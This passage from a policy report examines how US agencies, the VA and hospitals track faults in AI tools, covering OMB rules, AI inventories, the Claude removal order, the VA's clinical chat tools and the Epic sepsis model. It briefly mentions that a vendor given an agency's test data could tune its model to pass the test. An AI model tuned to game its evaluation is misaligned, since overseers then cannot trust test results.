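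Agencies must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of it. OMB should learn fairly quickly when an agency has dropped a safeguard. M-25-21 sets no similar deadline for telling OMB that a use has harmed someone.

OMB also chairs a Chief AI Officer Council, which includes the officers from the largest agencies and representatives of other bodies, such as the White House science office. The council coordinates how agencies develop and use AI, and promotes shared templates, formats, technical resources and good examples. It will close in April 2030 unless OMB extends it. Its listed tasks do not include collecting reports of faults, although its members are the people most likely to know about them. Agreeing on a common incident form would fit its work on shared formats and is probably the easiest improvement it could make.

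### What contracts can require

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), also known as M-25-22, is OMB's companion memo on buying AI, issued on the same day as M-25-21. Its rules cover contracts that agencies put out to tender from September 30, 2025, and later extensions of older contracts. They exclude common commercial products in which AI is only one feature, such as a word processor that also suggests text. A model could reach thousands of staff through such a product without these rules applying.

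Where the rules do apply, an agency's contract must let it evaluate the AI regularly, for example every three or six months. The agency must use its own test data for independent evaluations and should keep that data from the vendor, so that the vendor cannot tune the model to the test. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to do this. The contract cannot stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests its product or what those tests found, but the word "internally" does not clearly protect an agency that wants to warn another one.

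Agencies can largely choose whether their contracts protect them against a bad update. OMB encourages them to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. It tells them only to consider requiring notice of new AI features. An agency that doesn't negotiate these terms may have to rely on the vendor's standard terms, such as OpenAI's limited promise to email customers about updates.

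On March 6, 2026, GSA proposed a standard AI clause for contracts on its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts through which agencies buy most OneGov products. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) says the draft included requirements on managing changes and on performance, and would override a vendor's commercial terms. According to BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, it would also have required contractors to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. That duty would not have covered the county's forty wrong letters, because a wrong appeal deadline is not a cybersecurity incident.

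GSA then narrowed the proposal, and by August its title referred only to safeguarding data within large language models (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a "deviation", which agencies can use while formal rulemaking continues, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Summaries of the March draft are therefore a poor guide to what a vendor must now report. An agency that wants notice of faults or new model versions should check the October wording and add its own terms if necessary.

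The reactions to the October clause that Will (2026) collected in *‘Hallelujah’* were mostly about political bias and data protection. The clause requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Its definition of "government usage context" closely resembles a test proposed by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University. Under that test, data may deserve protection if, taken together, it reveals how the government operates, even when no single record does so. Anyone looking for a fault across agencies would need this kind of combined data. Protecting it from outsiders makes sense, but GSA or another federal body would need access to it for pooling to work.

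### What the inventory records

OMB's yearly inventory is the closest thing to a government-wide list of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* required agencies to submit their entries by December 22, 2025 and publish what they could by January 28, 2026. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research were exempt.

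OMB let agencies report each of twenty common AI uses once, no matter how many offices shared it. These included writing first drafts of documents, summarising long reports, generating code and searching for agency information. Any high-impact use still needed its own entry. OMB reasonably argued that listing every use of off-the-shelf software would be impracticable. But a general-purpose model is likely to have the most users for these common tasks, so agencies report the least detail about the uses where a shared fault could affect the most offices.

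For each individual entry, the guidance set out the following fields, though not every use had to answer all of them:

| Fields | What they record | Use in tracing a faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| ID, name, agency, bureau, email address | Who is responsible for the use | Provides someone to ask |
| Stage of development, start date, whether to withhold the entry from the public | Whether the use is planned, on trial, live or retired | Can rule out uses that started after the vendor fixed the fault |
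| Topic, type of AI, problem to solve, expected benefits, outputs | What the AI is for | May mention the model, if the writer chose to |
| Bought or built in-house, vendor's name | Who supplied the system | Identifies the supplier, which may not be the model's maker |
| Authority to operate, system name | Which system has security approval | Leads to a system whose technical records might identify the model |
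| Training and evaluation data, open data link, personal information, privacy assessment, demographic variables | What data the AI uses | Helps to judge who might be affected |
| Custom code, link to the source code | Whether the project has its own software | May reveal the model, if the code is public |
| High-impact or not | The agency's own judgement | Shows which uses to check first |
| For live high-impact uses only: testing, impact assessment, possible impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe, appeals, feedback | Mostly whether each safeguard exists | Shows whether anyone is monitoring, but not what they have found |

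The inventory has no dedicated field for the underlying model or its version, for how often staff use the AI, or for errors and complaints. Even when an agency described a use in full, the inventory therefore could not supply the number of errors or the number of uses needed to calculate an error rate.

Suppose a vendor announces that one version of its model, in service from March 3 to March 20, tended to drop dates from summaries. An OMB official who searched the inventory for the vendor's name would find agencies that bought from it directly. The search could miss agencies that reached the model through a cloud company or another firm's product, and it would probably miss every office whose summarising was covered by a collective report. The start dates in the entries it found would show which uses were live in March but not which version they ran. The official would have to email each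 contact to ask whether anyone had kept technical logs.

A required field for the model's name would greatly improve that search with little extra work. A field for the version would help less, because a yearly entry could be out of date within weeks. Agencies would do better to keep the version in their logs and state in the inventory who holds those logs.

### The order to stop using Claude

On February 27, 2026, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, following President Trump's directive to all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The directive came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over how the military could use Claude. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the department through its terms of service. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to keep safeguards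 against use in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Civilian agencies with no part in the dispute had to find out where they were using Claude and had six months to remove it.

FedScoop reviewed 20 public agency inventories for *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic at least once, which it called almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, yet a spokesman said roughly 100 of its engineers had been using Anthropic products to write code. The omission may be because generating code is one of the twenty uses that agencies could report collectively. If so, the Treasury could have followed the guidance without mentioning Claude.

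Other agencies reported more than the fields required. NASA named the version, Claude Sonnet 3.5, for two chatbots, one in a pilot and the other planned. The Office of Personnel Management disclosed a drafting and summarising tool that it was only trying out. So a small trial in one agency was easier to find than an established tool with 100 users in another.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' entry attributed a cybersecurity tool to a company called Andesite AI and noted that it used Claude Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock. Without that note, a search for Anthropic would not have found the entry. FedScoop warned that other entries might list only the cloud provider or another company whose product ran on Claude.

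The Department of Health and Human Services disabled its department-wide access to Claude. It then told the technology chiefs of its divisions to start contingency planning, focused on "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives". The department had turned off the main chatbot quickly, but it apparently still needed its divisions to work out which other systems relied on Claude.

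The undercount is evidence only about the public inventories. Agencies' technology staff could have had a fuller picture from contracts, bills and network logs, and nobody has published a complete count to compare with FedScoop's. Finding Claude was also easier than tracing many real faults would be, because agencies had months to look for any version of any Claude model. To trace the missing dates in the earlier example, they would have to find one version that was in service for less than three weeks, possibly while its errors were still causing harm.

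At least some agencies could stop using the model more easily than they could find where it was in use. GSA could remove Claude from its platform and catalogue, and the Treasury spokesman said that its engineers had switched to other companies' tools without difficulty. The State Department's StateChat, which thousands of staff use for drafting, translation and summarising, already ran on several models, so the department could remove Claude and keep the service. It was less clear whether NASA had a substitute ready for its two chatbots. But the order removed every use of every Claude model, good or bad. To deal with a fault in one kind of letter, an agency would need a way to stop only the affected uses, and it would have to know which systems produced those letters.

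The test ended early because a federal court in California paused the directive with a preliminary injunction on March 26, 27 days after GSA's announcement. GSA then restored Anthropic's products to their previous status, including on the Multiple Award Schedule. Agencies therefore never reached the six-month deadline for showing that they had found every use.

On October 27, 2026, GSA and Anthropic announced a new OneGov agreement, although Wilkinson reported that the company's legal battle with the Pentagon was continuing. According to Anthropic, weekly users of Claude for Government had by then grown about eightfold since February. Agencies had submitted their 2025 inventories before that growth began.

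## Veterans Affairs: general chat tools in clinical use

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to US military veterans through its Veterans Health Administration (VHA). VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT (built in-house) and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. Clinicians used them to draft notes and summarise patients' care, without the safeguards that VA applied to a specialised product that did similar work.

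VA's independent Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) began a review in October 2025. It published an early warning, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, on January 15, 2026, and its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, on June 11. VA OIG was concerned that VA had no reliable way to find out whether a chat tool had harmed a patient. Neither publication describes such a case.

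### Who ran the tools and who ran patient safety

Two small teams promoted the chat tools. The National AI Institute had three staff and was part of VHA's Digital Health Office. The Chief AI Officer's team was part of VA's Office of Information and Technology. In January, VA OIG described their link as an informal collaboration between the institute's acting director and the Chief AI Officer.

Both teams helped clinicians use the tools by writing tip sheets, giving online presentations and hosting discussion sites on Microsoft Teams. VA also circulated instructions for writing clinical documentation with VA GPT. Yet one VA AI leader told VA OIG that the two tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

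A third body, VHA's National Center for Patient Safety, was responsible for patient safety, but the AI teams did not coordinate with it when they introduced the tools for clinical use. The centre's AI lead told VA OIG that "patient safety should be involved … even for awareness", but reported only one meeting with the Digital Health Office about AI. The centre's attempts at further contact had not led to a joint working group.

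The two sides probably did not cooperate because nothing in the approval process required them to meet. VA OIG does not accuse either of refusing. VHA's offices and field staff could even develop or buy AI without formal approval, and consulting the AI teams was optional. Because VA had not classed the chat tools as high-impact under the federal rules, it also did not have to do the impact assessment that might have brought in a safety specialist.

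### Two approvals for similar work

The specialised product was Ambient AI Scribe, the same kind of tool that England's hospitals are adopting. According to ExecutiveBiz, VA began piloting it at 10 medical centres in October 2025. VA classed the scribe as high-impact, so it had to test the product before use, assess its impact and monitor it for harm.

The best evidence that clinicians were using the chat tools for the same job comes from an app that two VHA employees built for colleagues to share prompts. VA OIG found 135 prompts there and judged 79 to be clinical. Of those, 56 were for clinical notes, 17 for summaries and six for other purposes.

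| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Drafting notes of appointments | General tasks |
| Availability | Ten medical centres at first | Staff across VA |
| VA's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Checks before use | Testing and an impact assessment | General training and tips, but no central evaluation of clinical prompts or their output |
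| Checks during use | Monitoring of performance and possible harm | No means of measuring clinical use |
| How a draft enters the health record | The software can insert it automatically | The clinician can copy it in |

The entry on automatic insertion comes from a contracting notice quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*. Automatic insertion could make errors easier to trace, because the software that inserts a note could also record where the note came from. Copying and pasting leaves no such record unless someone has set up a way to make one.

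The 135 prompts are weak evidence of how much clinicians relied on the tools. Staff chose which prompts to share, and a single doctor might have used a prompt once, or hundreds might have used it every day. VA OIG could offer only an indirect indication of interest, the number of active users on the two Teams sites over 90 days (10,997 and 4,835). Some news coverage reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chat tools. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a blog post, suggests that this figure came from adding those two numbers. The sum would count anyone active on both sites twice, and it measures activity on discussion sites, not use of the tools with patients.

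VA's inventory of AI uses helps explain how similar work received different treatment. According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, the 2025 inventory listed 367 uses, of which VA judged 215 high-impact and 152 not. VA listed nothing in a further category, for uses that federal rules presume to be high-impact but that an agency has decided are not. If officials had considered the use of chat tools to draft clinical notes and decided to exempt it, one might expect to find that decision there.

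VA may never have considered clinical use as a separate use. MeriTalk reports that the inventory presented VA GPT as a chat interface for VA employees in general. The federal rules classify uses, but VA appears to have classified the whole tool. This made little difference for the scribe, which has one main use, but the risk of a chat tool varies with how it is used.

VA had no measure of clinical use, so it could not show that the chat tools warranted a lighter approach than the scribe. Clinicians might have used the chat tools only occasionally, while the scribe is meant to draft notes routinely.

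### Why VA's leaders chose a lighter approach

In interviews with VA OIG, VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the responsibility of the individual user. On this view, a doctor should judge whether to believe a chatbot's answer, just as they have to with anything they look up online.

VA OIG called the analogy to a search engine flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chat tool combines and transforms its sources to produce something new, such as an appointment note drafted from a transcript. The analogy was also a poor fit because neither tool could search the web at the time of the review. VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can.

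Users also have to check the two kinds of tool differently. Someone who doubts a search result can open the page and see who wrote it. A doctor checking a drafted note has to compare it with the whole conversation, and omissions are especially easy to miss because nothing on the page hints at them. Checking thoroughly may take up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

An official responded to the January warning by telling Nextgov/FCW that AI was only "a support tool" for clinicians and that staff always make the decisions about care. But the scribe is also a support tool that leaves those decisions to staff, and VA classed it as high-impact.

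VA's leaders also told VA OIG that they had put giving staff rapid access to the tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to minimise unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That guidance closely follows OMB's memo on AI use, which told agencies to remove needless requirements. But the memo leaves it to trained officials to accept risk. A doctor deciding between appointments whether to paste a draft into a record is not in that position, and sees only one draft at a time.

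There are some good reasons to deploy these tools quickly. Kimberly McManus, VA's acting Chief AI Officer, said in September 2026 that some employees had saved up to six hours a week with general-purpose tools, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*. McManus added that "there is risk of not deploying technology". Clinicians who spend less time on paperwork can spend more with patients, and a year-long review would delay that benefit. But testing the most popular prompts for clinical notes would take much less time, and clinicians could keep using the tools for other work during the tests.

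VA OIG's inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents for the June report. They decided this was not a high-impact use because the tool's output was not the principal basis for any decision. Their reasoning closely resembles that of the leaders they were criticising, but the inspectors used standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and they checked the output against the source material. VA had not arranged anything comparable for the prompts its clinicians were sharing.

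### How often drafted notes go wrong

VA OIG had no error rates from VA's own tools, so it cited a published study. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on transcripts from PriMock, a collection of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments, changing the prompt or the steps the model followed to write its notes. Each experiment produced 25 notes, 450 in all.

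Fifty doctors checked the sentences, with two reviewing each one and a senior clinician settling disagreements. The reviewers counted a sentence in a note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was missing from the note. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

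| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 | 19 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 | 64 |

The percentages that VA OIG quotes make errors look rarer than they would seem to a clinician. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence means roughly two hallucinations in every five notes. There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but the omission percentage is only a little more than twice as high because it is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which far outnumbered those in the notes.

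These figures do not show that the notes were worse than a doctor's. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people. The 450 notes in their own study averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not have counted errors in the same way, but VA's leaders can fairly cite it to anyone who assumes that a clinician working alone would have made no mistakes.

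Results also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. One structured prompt produced four major hallucinations and 24 major omissions in 25 notes. A revised version, with a different template and more detailed style rules, reduced these to one and ten. When the researchers instead had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose to 25 and major omissions to 47.

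This is probably the study's most useful result for VA. VA clinicians were sharing dozens of clinical-note prompts that VA had never compared. A doctor who tried two on a few patients could not reliably tell which was safer. VA could run the popular prompts on the same set of consultations and have clinicians mark the errors, much as the researchers did. VA OIG likewise suggested an organised way to refine prompts and test their error rates.

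The 1.47% figure should not be taken as the error rate at VA. The study used one model, now several generations old, and a small set of consultations. The researchers worked at Tortus AI, which makes software for clinical notes, and were improving their own system during the study. The study's average combines results from good and bad prompts in proportions unrelated to those VA's clinicians use. The rate at VA may be lower with newer models or higher when hurried users rely on untested prompts. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates, so the figure VA OIG chose is the lowest in that range.

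### How a wrong note loses its origin

In a hypothetical example, a doctor tells a veteran with failing kidneys to stop taking ibuprofen. The doctor pastes a transcript of the appointment into VA GPT, using a colleague's prompt, and VA GPT returns a draft plan that includes "continue ibuprofen". The doctor is running late, skims the draft, copies it into the health record and signs it. Errors that contradict what someone said in the consultation made up 30% of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found.

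The note has no label showing that a model drafted it, so anyone who opens the record will assume the doctor wrote it.

Two months later a nurse at another clinic reads the plan and tells the veteran to keep taking the tablets. He is hospitalised with a kidney injury, and a member of the ward staff notices that his medicines conflict with his condition and files a report in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system. VHA shares this web-based database with the Defense Health Agency (2024), which runs military hospitals and clinics, and staff of both organisations use it to report medical errors and near misses.

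The person filing the report knows that a patient took the wrong medicine but did not see how the doctor drafted the note. At the time of VA OIG's review, the reporting form did not list AI as a possible cause. A patient safety manager reads the report, finds a wrong instruction in a signed note, and records a medication error. The National Center for Patient Safety's AI lead told VA OIG that managers might well classify an incident by what happened to the patient and leave out AI's role. "It's very tricky," the AI lead said. "We don't have the best answer yet."

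An analyst could not use health records to find every incident involving a chat tool either, because VA could not identify which records AI had helped to write. VA may have kept a log of the doctor's conversation with VA GPT, but nobody investigating a medication error would have had a reason to look for it. Only the doctor could connect the error to the chat tool, and the doctor may never learn that the veteran went to the hospital. If the same prompt produced the same error at ten clinics, the reports would appear to describe unrelated mistakes by ten doctors.

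| Party | What it could see | Whom it could tell | What it could stop or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Their own drafts and the appointments behind them | Patient safety staff, or colleagues on Teams | Their own use of the tools |
| The two AI teams | Prompts and comments that staff chose to share | VA's leaders and, in principle, the patient safety centre | Training and advice; the Chief AI Officer could also class a use as high-impact |
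| National Center for Patient Safety | Incident reports with nothing to mark the role of AI | The AI teams and VHA's leaders | Safety training and investigations, but not the shared form without the Defense Health Agency |
| Under Secretary for Health, who heads VHA | Whatever the others passed on | Anyone in VHA | The rules for clinical use throughout VHA |

The patient safety centre had noticed the gap in the form before VA OIG published anything. In 2025 it asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the list of causes, but the request led to no formal decision. Sharing a reporting system lets two large health services pool their incident reports, but neither can readily change the form alone.

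### No mention of AI in about 180,000 reports a year

VA OIG searched the reporting system for references to AI and found none. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, so the rule of three would put the true rate below 1 in 60,000 if staff noticed and recorded every case. VA could not rely on staff to do that, so the search result does not show that such cases are rare.

Suppose that staff report 5% of the harmful errors that begin with a chat tool, and that one in 20 of those reports mentions AI. A search of the reports for mentions of AI would then find only one in 400 of these errors. Even if the tools had caused 400 harmful errors, there would be a 37% chance of finding no mention. If the people filing reports never knew that a chatbot was involved, the search would find nothing, however many errors there were.

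The search result is also too clean to be a believable record of how AI performed. According to U.S. Medicine, 253 of the uses in VA's inventory were in VHA, and some of VA's AI tools were already helping doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Among so many reports, one would expect at least a few staff to blame an AI tool, rightly or wrongly. Apparently nobody did, which suggests that the system was failing to capture AI's involvement. The lack of such reports is therefore almost no evidence of how often the chat tools caused harm, and it should not be treated as a sign of hidden injuries either.

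Even a full count of incidents would have lacked a denominator, because VA could not measure how often clinicians used the tools.

### What VA has promised and done

The January warning had some effect before the full report came out. VA's AI leaders gave the National Center for Patient Safety a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI for VHA. The centre planned to work with the Defense Health Agency on adding an AI category to the next update of the reporting system, and to teach staff to recognise and report incidents involving AI. It also wanted investigators to consider AI as a contributing factor when analysing the root causes of incidents.

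In the invented case, the change to investigations would probably help more than the new category. The person on the ward could not tick a box for AI without knowing that the doctor had used AI, but an investigator could ask the doctor. Such investigations take a lot of work, so hospitals tend to keep them for serious events. A label on the note would help in many more cases, especially if it also included the tool, the model version and the prompt.

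VA OIG made three recommendations in June, all addressed to the Under Secretary for Health, John Bartrum. VHA set April 2027 as the target date for each.

| Recommendation | VHA's answer | What VHA promised |
|---|---|---|
| Define which clinical uses of the chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks | Agreed in principle | Guidance on testing, impact assessments, monitoring, training and transparency, with penalties for inappropriate use |
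| Evaluate whether safeguards like those for Ambient AI Scribe should apply to the chat tools | Agreed | Quality checks before and during clinical use |
| Build AI risks into existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report them | Agreed | Teaching materials, and reporting systems that track AI incidents |

In its answer to the second recommendation, VA comes close to accepting the scribe's safeguards for the chat tools. The answer includes testing before use, impact assessments and continuing monitoring, but it does not commit VA to classifying any use of the chat tools as high-impact, which would make those safeguards mandatory under the federal rules.

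The promised penalties could discourage the reporting that VHA wants. A doctor who fears punishment for misusing VA GPT has a reason to stay silent when something goes wrong. Penalties may be necessary for reckless use, but VHA would learn more if it protected people who report their own mistakes. The Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, has recommended voluntary, blinded reporting of AI incidents.

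In July 2026 VA OIG still listed all three recommendations as open, which was expected because the target date was nine months away. By then the people responsible had begun to change. Bartrum, who had signed VHA's reply in May, resigned in July, and FedScoop reported that John Figueroa had taken over as acting head of VHA. VA's chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March, according to Bureaucracy Times. McManus, who later became acting Chief AI Officer, is familiar with the subject, having co-written a 2023 position paper that VA OIG cites on the need for "clear guidance and guardrails".

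VA has continued to expand its use of AI. In September McManus said that more tools would arrive soon. The same month, Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that VA was seeking a department-wide contract for the scribe. ExecutiveBiz describes plans to extend it to more than 130 medical centres and to improve monitoring across the system. If the scribe replaces the chat tools for most clinical notes, much of this work will move to a product that VA already monitors. Clinicians would still have the chat tools for summarising records and other tasks the scribe cannot do.

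Better reporting inside VA would not by itself warn other agencies. VA officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that privacy policy can prohibit sharing information with other agencies and so hinder joint work on the risks of generative AI. Carol Harris, a director at the office, reported this in her September 2025 testimony on VA's use of AI, *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (Harris, 2025). If VA traced a run of wrong notes to a fault in Copilot Chat, it would need a way to describe the fault to other agencies without passing on patients' records.

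## Hospitals and clinics: the Epic sepsis model and Ontario's AI scribes

VA's inspector can look into any of its hospitals. Most hospitals and clinics that use the same AI product share no inspector, so it is less clear who should test the product and who should hear about its failures. In the United States, hundreds of hospitals switched on a sepsis warning tool made by Epic Systems, and each had to decide for itself whether to check how well the tool worked. In Ontario, a provincial agency tested AI scribes once for all the clinics that might buy them.

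The Epic tool predicted only sepsis, so it is an imperfect guide to general-purpose models. But researchers have measured its performance at many hospitals, and the wide use of this weak product is unusually well documented.

### Four years without an independent test

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment can save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, offered its customers a sepsis model that combined vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other data into a score from 0 to 100. Epic built the first version from the records of three health systems.

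University of Colorado Health licensed the model in 2017. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, tested it on 8,206 stays at five of the system's hospitals between June and October that year. One member of the team worked for Epic.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The Epic model scored 0.73, against 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already used. But it reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

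In June 2021, four years after Colorado's hospitals began calculating the scores, Wong, Otles and colleagues published what they described as the first independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

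At the threshold Michigan used, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and in 843 of them, about one in eight, the patient had sepsis. It missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, two-thirds of the total. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients it could have helped most. According to Fierce Healthcare, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model by then.

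Michigan had enough sepsis cases, about eight a day, to detect the failure on its own. By a standard approximation, 100 cases would have been enough to estimate the AUC with a margin of error of about 0.06 and so tell 0.63 from 0.76. Michigan could have collected those cases in under two weeks, though its analysts would have needed longer to confirm which patients had sepsis. A small hospital with two cases a week would have needed about a year.

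So a large hospital could have seen the problem in its own records, told Epic, and raised its alert threshold or switched the tool off, but it could not do either for other hospitals. The Michigan team warned them by publishing in a medical journal 20 months after the last hospital stay in the study.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It said that Michigan's alert threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, while a higher one would be better for doctors and nurses on the wards. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see the formula and look up accuracy figures on a customer website.

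A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed more patients with sepsis. It could not have improved the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

Epic had a better defence in how it defined sepsis. Its analysis relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team also used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Bennett's team also used diagnosis codes, and their 0.73 was much closer to Epic's range. The definition may therefore explain part of the gap, although the two studies also covered different patients.

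The timing of the alerts mattered even more. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when researchers later tested the model using only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. A hospital that tested only whether high scores correlated with sepsis might have been satisfied with a tool that gave its doctors little new information.

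### Different results at nine hospitals

Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported in 2023 on nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. They later supplied the figures for each hospital to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*:

| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUC |
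|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The results at all nine hospitals fell below Epic's range. One hospital with a result of 0.69 might have attributed it to its own patients or records, but nine low results together point to a problem with the model or Epic's figures.

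The average AUC across the nine hospitals was 0.65, but the model was barely better than chance at Hospitals A and B, which accounted for 41% of the encounters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Anyone pooling such results would need to keep each hospital's figure separate, since a national average could reassure hospitals where the model performs poorly.

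### A better version that not everyone adopted

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). Epic replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016, and let hospitals train the new version on their own patients' records.

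Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of Epic's model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and beat the old version at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so its performance varied by site.

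In August 2025, three years after the new version's release, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Some organisations may have had good reasons to keep the old version, such as having too few records for local training, for which Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. But a hospital could not know whether keeping the old version was reasonable without measuring how it performed there.

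Local training also limits what one hospital can learn from another. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new version, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed more patients using Emory's threshold. Even at these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the encounters with alerts involved sepsis, so staff still had many false alarms.

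### How many hospitals test locally

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey answered by 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota's summary. Of those, 61% had used local data to evaluate the models' accuracy and 44% had used it to check them for bias, according to MedTech Dive. On those figures, roughly 600 hospitals were using predictive models without having tested their accuracy on their own patients.

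Hospitals that developed their own tools were more likely to test them locally than hospitals that used one from their health record vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals were therefore less likely to check the tools they shared with other hospitals. This may be because a hospital that builds a tool already has the staff to test it, while others assume that a vendor with hundreds of customers has tested its own. Testing was also more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those in a larger health system.

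The share of US hospitals using predictive AI built into their health records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, according to the federal health department's office for health technology policy (ASTP, 2025).

The survey covers predictive models, so it does not show how many hospitals test scribes or chat tools. Fewer may do so, because the output is harder to check. The sepsis model produces a single number, and the hospital usually finds out later whether the patient had sepsis, so analysts can compare the two for thousands of patients. Clinicians have to check drafted notes one by one. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a prediction model silently at first, recording its scores without acting on them. A hospital could test a scribe the same way, but this would take much more of its clinicians' time.

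### How Ontario scored the scribes

Ontario's arrangement spared clinics much of this work. In April 2025, Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, opened a three-year list of approved scribe vendors. It designed the selection process in consultation with the Ministry of Health, Ontario Health and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. Clinics can buy from vendors on the list or from others. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports 20 approved vendors, but Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* (2025), a web page for buyers, lists 29.

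Vendors first had to declare that their products met certain requirements, including security controls and comprehensive notes. Those that did so went on to a second stage, where they needed 371 points out of 530:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Approved vendors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
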